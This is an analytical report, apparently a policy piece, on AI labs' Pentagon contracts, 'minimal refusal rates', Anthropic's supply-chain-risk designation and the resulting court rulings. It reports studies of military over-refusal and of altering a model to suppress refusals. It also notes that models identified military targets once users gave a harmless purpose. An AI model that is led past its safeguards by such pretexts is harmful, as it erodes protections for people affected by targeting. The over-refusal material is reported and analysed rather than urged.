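OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon. The published text allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but adds limits, which the company presents as three red lines.

| Red line | What the published wording forbids | What it leaves to existing law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | When human control is required |
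| High-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Which decisions need approval |
| Mass domestic surveillance | February: "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. March: intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | What counts as surveillance, and what happens to data collected incidentally |

The limit on weapons adds little to existing rules. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept obtain the contracts, concluded that the wording does nothing to constrain the Pentagon, a conclusion cited in Warren's letter.

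OpenAI relies more on limiting where the model runs. It supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio would need one, but a drone with a working link could take instructions from a model in a data centre. The restriction therefore rules out some autonomous weapons but not all.

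OpenAI also says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text supports this only in the sentence on testing, which cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so if Hegseth weakened the policy, he could plausibly argue that he had weakened the contract too. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation.

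The March wording on surveillance goes further than the rest because it restricts the use of purchased data. The Pentagon considers that use legal, so it agreed to a limit that "any lawful use" would not have imposed. But the new sentences forbid only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Intelligence agencies that target foreigners also collect Americans' messages, a practice they call incidental collection. Warren asked Altman whether storing such data and searching it later would count as deliberate, which is unclear from the published wording.

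OpenAI says the Pentagon has also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That should exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought the location data, but not every Pentagon office that might want to analyse such data. The promise is not in the two sentences OpenAI quotes from the March addition. Carson told The Intercept that he doubted it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

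Outsiders would need the full contract to check this. When a member of the public asked for the relevant terms, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that she was not obliged to share them. She had also said that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale, although a declassified government report from 2022 says that agencies including the Pentagon collected it. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, that may explain why the February wording left the gap.

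Axios reported on 2 March that the two sides had agreed on the additions but had not signed them. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflected the company's red lines. Without the full text, outsiders still can't check how the agreement defines its terms, what OpenAI's filters may block, or what its engineers may see and report.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

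A model may refuse a request even if the contract permits it. One document shows that the Pentagon wanted to address this directly. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to this. The Intercept received the document, labelled P00003, through its lawsuit, in which it had asked for final contracts and no drafts. The document was not marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded version with the same label.

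When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a definite date.

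OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Its spokesperson said the company had "never agreed" to such a requirement. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if the phrase had been in a contract that was later replaced. The 27 February agreement cannot be used to check either account, because the government blacked out its section on mission models.

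The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI supplied. The signed paper of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer count against OpenAI's account. But the lawyer may have trusted a file that officials had released by mistake, and the signed paper could refer to a later draft under the same number. Releasing the correct P00003 would settle the matter.

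It is also unclear what "minimal" meant. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant little or no safeguarding. More modestly, it may have meant that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to stop the model from refusing ordinary military questions. For instance, the public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to prioritise targets for drone strikes, which is routine work for a military planner. The definition includes no number or set of test questions, so it fits either reading.

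### Models built or tuned for government

The best-documented government model is Anthropic's Claude Gov. Mowshowitz writes that it handled classified material better than the public Claude and had extra skills for national security work. It could still refuse requests, and separate classifiers could block them or flag them for later review. Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. He adds that nobody had publicly claimed it had wrongly refused a request.

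OpenAI, by contrast, says other labs "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It says it would not supply a model with its guardrails off. It does not name Anthropic there, but elsewhere on the page it says its own contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz sympathises with Anthropic, OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal, and neither published test results for the government models.

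According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's chatbot on GenAI.mil, went through months of security testing before launch. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a custom, "safety-forward" version, which could mean that it refuses requests often or that it rarely needs to.

At a conference in September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was overseeing the switch away from Anthropic and had reason to call it a success. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's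 lack of agents and connections to other software, not to refusals.

Tuning a model for military work can also mean teaching it new skills. Markoff, a specialist quoted in Defense One (2026), says models like Claude cannot do the detailed time and distance calculations needed to coordinate a large strike. A planner who needs those calculations needs different software, because a model that refuses less often would still be unable to do them.

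It is on record that labs made separate versions of their models for government and that the Pentagon sought fewer refusals from OpenAI. No public test compares the military versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini with the public ones, but the military versions probably refuse less, since a model that refused to answer questions about weapons would soon annoy its users.

### How often models refuse, and how often they are wrong

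Tests of public models give some idea of the problem the Pentagon wanted to solve. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might really ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second AI model classified the reply as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

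| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded or left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58% | 42% | under 1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39% | 45% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 17% | 83% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The two public Claude models answered roughly ten times as many military questions as GPT-5.2, even though Anthropic was insisting on stricter contract terms. This suggests why the Pentagon might have raised refusals with OpenAI in particular, though the models it received may have behaved quite differently from the public ones.

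DeepSeek answered more of the questions than any other public model. But other Chinese models refused far more often, and MiniMax M2 answered only 9%.

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse soldiers in ordinary work. An evasive reply without any of the listed phrases would count as an answer, as would a wrong one. The questions are private, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

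EdgeRunner's researchers also tested their own product, an open model from OpenAI that the company had tuned for military tasks. It refused 97% of the questions, the same as the original model. Training a model on military material evidently does not make it more willing to answer. The researchers then altered the model specifically to suppress refusals, which raised its answer rate from 3% to 70% and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%.

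*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military law and doctrine, found far fewer refusals. The highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7%, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of these questions, compared with 26% of the veterans' questions. A contract that promises "minimal" refusals therefore means little unless it names the test used to measure them.

Refusals in *ARMOR 2025* were rare, but they clustered around serious matters such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Wrong answers were much more common. The best models answered 95% of questions correctly and the worst 81%. For a soldier asking about the rules for opening fire, a confident mistake is probably more dangerous than a refusal, because a refusal at least leads the soldier to consult a lawyer or a manual.

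Learned refusals are also easy to get around. The testing company Vals AI found that about half of commercial models identified military targets when first asked, and almost all did once the user gave a harmless purpose (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*).

Anthropic's September tests measured how well models could write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, not whether they would agree to do so. Code by Claude Opus 5, the best of them, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Across all nine settings it hit the target on only 20%, and it almost never hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. A military user who gets an answer from such a model still has to test whether it works.

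In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that the tests labs use to decide whether a model is safe to sell leave out military decision-making and the law of war. They want the Pentagon to test the model together with its data, its screens and the officers who use it, at the pace of a real operation. An officer with seconds to review each target may approve whatever the software suggests, even if the model would have answered correctly in a quiet test. They cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, but object that speed does not show the checks were accurate. According to the same report, the centre responsible for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine over 2025.

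## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's last two restrictions on how the military could use Claude were promises in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon still came to treat them as a threat to national security. The resulting lawsuits have made public many of the two sides' emails and memos, so this dispute is much better documented than OpenAI's negotiations.

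### From negotiation to ultimatum

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and government customers praised Claude. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, which went well beyond the exceptions the company announced in 2024. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

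The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection, but they would make the worry about surveillance more pressing.

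From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for such a call, though Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility. Michael later described it in a memorandum as a demand for "an approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any such role beyond the usage policy.

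Both sides also argued in public. In his January strategy, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" clauses throughout the department, and news reports quoted him saying he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a published essay, and discussed the same subject with The New York Times on 12 February.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable. But he added that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain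 risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He began *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its terms. He therefore shared much of the arms-race argument and disputed only its implications.

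The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant what they said, they largely agreed about what the military should do with Claude and disagreed about who could decide. They may have agreed less than this suggests, though, because the Pentagon considers it legal to buy Americans' location data, and Anthropic might well have called a large-scale search of such data mass surveillance.

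### The ban and the designation

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase the technology out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounting.

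Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, dates the order to 6 March.) Michael was still negotiating while the paperwork went through. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

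The formal notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the notice plainly applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that reading, a company that supplied boots to the Pentagon could keep using Claude for its own accounts.

### The Pentagon's security reasoning

Michael's memorandum argued that AI models are very vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It said the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He said it grew further when the company's leaders questioned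 the military's use of Claude during active operations.

That last complaint concerns a remark that an Anthropic executive made to a Pentagon contractor. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave the appeal court copies of press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, though officials who had just sent forces into a foreign country could reasonably be alarmed if a supplier started asking questions about the operation.

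The government largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Once engineers have installed a model on the Pentagon's systems, the model stays fixed. The Northern District of California summarised evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic can't reach or alter an installed model or read users' prompts. A monitoring program on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. This contradicts Mowshowitz's earlier account, in which Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

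A more serious worry was that the Pentagon will want new versions of the model, and whoever trains the next one could make it refuse more requests. The closest thing to an example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some staff prompts in 2025. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice, but the incident shows that training meant for the public can interfere with legitimate government work.

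Testing should catch most such refusals. But at a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has difficulty evaluating them (Fortune, 2026). They have a point, because no set of tests can cover every situation, but it applies equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The argument is also awkward for the Pentagon, because six months earlier Hegseth had listed test and evaluation among the barriers to remove. If officials can't tell how a model will behave in combat, they have a reason to field it more slowly, whichever company made it.

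### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military computers to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

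| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | A similar list that includes "manipulate" |
| Who heard the case | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |

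The courts differed from the start. On 26 March, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war. MeriTalk explained that this designation still kept Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

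### Lin's ruling

Lin's August ruling rested mainly on free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin thought the measures were plainly a response to Anthropic's views and public statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures, and Michael's memorandum cited its conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found this unproven, because the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The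 government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that if this was the real fear, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

Government lawyers also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking. Lin read the same emails as evidence of two separate efforts, one to reach a deal and one to make a public example of the company.

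She held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and nothing in the record showed which milder measures it had considered. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. But she described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

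Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both. At the May hearing, they had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas began with the words of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. In his view, training Claude to do some things and decline others is manipulation, however good the intention, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not help the company, he reasoned, because the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic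 would train. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

He also accepted Hegseth's choice of "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic complained that it had received no warning, but Katsas thought the need for speed justified that. The Pentagon had also sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June, so an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. He agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

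Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the act covers deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice, to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

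Henderson's reading seems better. Katsas can fairly say that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in the older law, but "any person" only widens the range of people who might pose a risk. The phrase would cover a disgruntled American engineer who planted a fault in a model, and so would her reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest different threats.

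Katsas's definition is also too broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so by his test every one of them manipulates its product. That includes OpenAI, whose published terms with the Pentagon contain limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only the Pentagon's judgement about whom to trust separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and Katsas's opinion leaves judges little room to question it.

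The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The two courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted, partly because they were judging different actions. Katsas had to explain only the exclusion under the 2018 act, whereas Lin also had to rule on Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, and the insults in the two men's posts were direct evidence of their motives.

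### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

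Anthropic has unusually broad support. Before the September ruling, outside groups filed fifteen briefs supporting it and one supporting the Pentagon. Its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, former service secretaries, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians. The number of briefs is little guide to the legal merits. Hegseth had used the race with China to justify removing suppliers' restrictions, but some of Anthropic's supporters used it to defend them. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and other former security officials asked for a rehearing, and Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports the claim in these filings that the company's position strengthens America's global edge in AI.

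For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets defence contractors buy it for other purposes.

### The move to other suppliers

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater" and said Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. The government later cited the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the article about it appeared on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

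By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In September Vincent reported that the Pentagon was about to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about a month after the original 180 days ran out.

The government did not give up Anthropic's products altogether. In April the company began offering its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's model while another was removing the company as a danger. Lin noted that the government submitted no evidence to explain this.

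### Costs to Anthropic and its customers

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's post almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models that day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week.

Private customers grew worried too, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple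 billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be more than a tenth of the $19 billion in annual revenue that the Financial Times reported in March.

Anthropic made those forecasts to persuade a judge, and Lin then blocked the broadest measures. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of its planned stock market listing. The actual loss is hard to measure because Anthropic's business was growing quickly and nobody can observe the contracts it would otherwise have won.

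Many contractors had used Claude to write software or documents that were now part of what they sold to the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on whether such work was still allowed, and some cancelled contracts or froze partnerships. The September ruling revived the worry. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Doing so would go further than the law requires and come close to carrying out the boycott that Lin had struck down.

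Anthropic also won support from its competitors' staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Google's staff, who had protested against their own employer's military work in 2018, were now defending a rival's right to set terms for such work. They had less influence over the outcome than in 2018, because the Pentagon did not need their consent and their employers were competing for the business.

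### A buyer's choice or a punishment

The Pentagon's defenders see an ordinary purchasing decision with unusually high stakes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wrote the only brief on its side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he concedes that "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful uses. He had argued earlier, in *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026), that dictating the terms of war is a job for the government, including Congress, and not for any company.

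The case for the designation is stronger than Anthropic's supporters usually acknowledge. Claude had reached the Pentagon largely through other companies' products, mainly Palantir's, so cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would have left Claude in Maven. The designation removed it from every contractor's work at once. The Pentagon could have asked Palantir and the other contractors to switch models, but that would have been slower, and the United States was at war with Iran.

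Officials' treatment of Anthropic is easier to explain if they wanted to make an example of the company than if they feared sabotage. They announced the penalty before they had written down the reasons for it, threatened to declare the same product essential, and kept negotiating to buy it. If the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it wouldn't have needed to call Anthropic a traitor or forbid its other suppliers to deal with the company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

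It is less certain what they were punishing. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to a contract term. This supports Katsas, since it suggests that Hegseth would have gone ahead even if the company had refused quietly. However, the dispute was already in the newspapers by then, so irritation at the coverage could have prompted the threat. The ultimatum also damages the Pentagon's security case, because a supplier that might sabotage its product would still be a risk after signing a contract.

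The designation looks most like a negotiating threat that was then carried out. Lin's finding of retaliation for speech fits the posts and the boycott well, but the narrower exclusion less well, because a company can refuse a contract term without expressing an opinion. Henderson's objection fits the exclusion better. Congress gave the Pentagon a power to keep out saboteurs, and Hegseth used it against a company that had openly turned down his terms.

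### Bargaining power

The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer, since Anthropic's agreement with the CDAO was worth at most $100 million a year. The designation gave it more, because it could frighten away customers who had nothing to do with the military. If Anthropic's estimate of "multiple billions" for 2026 was right, the designation put at least twenty times as much money at risk as the agreement was worth in a year. Lin's rulings reduced the leverage from the designation, and the D.C. Circuit restored part of it.

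Anthropic's main leverage was that Claude was good and already installed. Even Trump's angry post gave the Pentagon six months to remove it. This leverage protected the company only until rivals could replace it, as Hegseth had told Amodei at their meeting, and OpenAI was ready the day Trump posted. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, compel a company to supply him or do without a leading model.

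OpenAI's terms suggest that the Pentagon could accept some written limits on the same subjects, as long as the supplier did not claim final authority. The dispute may even have helped OpenAI obtain the March addition on purchased data, since the Pentagon had strong reason not to lose a second supplier within a week.

Anthropic regained some influence with Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could replace Claude with ChatGPT for summarising reports, but they had fewer substitutes for Mythos. A supplier's power to set terms therefore depends heavily on how far ahead of its competitors it is, and in this industry a lead can disappear within months.

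The dispute hurt the Pentagon too. During a war, it began removing a model that its own secretary had called exquisite, because of a disagreement over two uses it said it had no interest in. A government that expects a long contest with China might sensibly accept that loss to keep control of its weapons. But the decision is harder to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot tolerate a few months' delay in getting the best commercial AI to its forces.

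## Whether military demand changes what is developed and released

Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk threatened far more of its revenue than the Pentagon had agreed to pay the company. The military can therefore influence an AI company without being one of its larger customers. Besides paying for work, it can ask for particular features, share data and problems that developers would not otherwise see, or affect a model's release date.

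### What $200 million means to each company

The CDAO's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a ceiling of $200 million. If the Pentagon spent the full amount on each agreement over two years, each lab would receive $100 million a year. The table compares that sum with each lab's revenue, and also with the revenue of Palantir and Scale AI.

| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
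|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | over $400 billion (2025) | under 0.03% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion (at the pace of July to September 2026) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion (at the pace of late 2025) | 0.5% |
| Palantir | $4.5 billion (2025) | 2% |
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | 11% |
| xAI | $430 million (at the pace of July to September 2025) | 23% |

Anthropic's figure comes from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in three months. The figures for Alphabet, OpenAI and Palantir are the companies' own, and Bloomberg reported those for Scale and xAI. Several are at least a year old, so the current share is smaller for a company that has kept growing. Scale may be an exception, since it lost OpenAI's work in 2025.

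At its latest pace, Anthropic earns $100 million in about 13 hours. Its price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Actual military payments have been far below the contract ceiling. By March 2026, the CDAO had committed about $2 million to OpenAI. The labs may be hoping for much larger production orders later, but even $1 billion a year would be only 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

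For xAI, $100 million would have been a lot of money in 2025. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI and already depended on the government for much of its launch business, so it has other reasons to maintain good relations with the Pentagon.

Palantir depends on military customers. Defence contracts brought it $903 million in fiscal 2025 by Toh and Ayoub's count, about a fifth of its revenue, and it also has large civilian government contracts. In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm, put about $2 million into the company early on, and a surge in military work made it profitable in 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A customer that important can decide what a company builds, as the military did with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Scale started with commercial customers and depends less on the military than Palantir does, but a few large military orders could now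 change its priorities.

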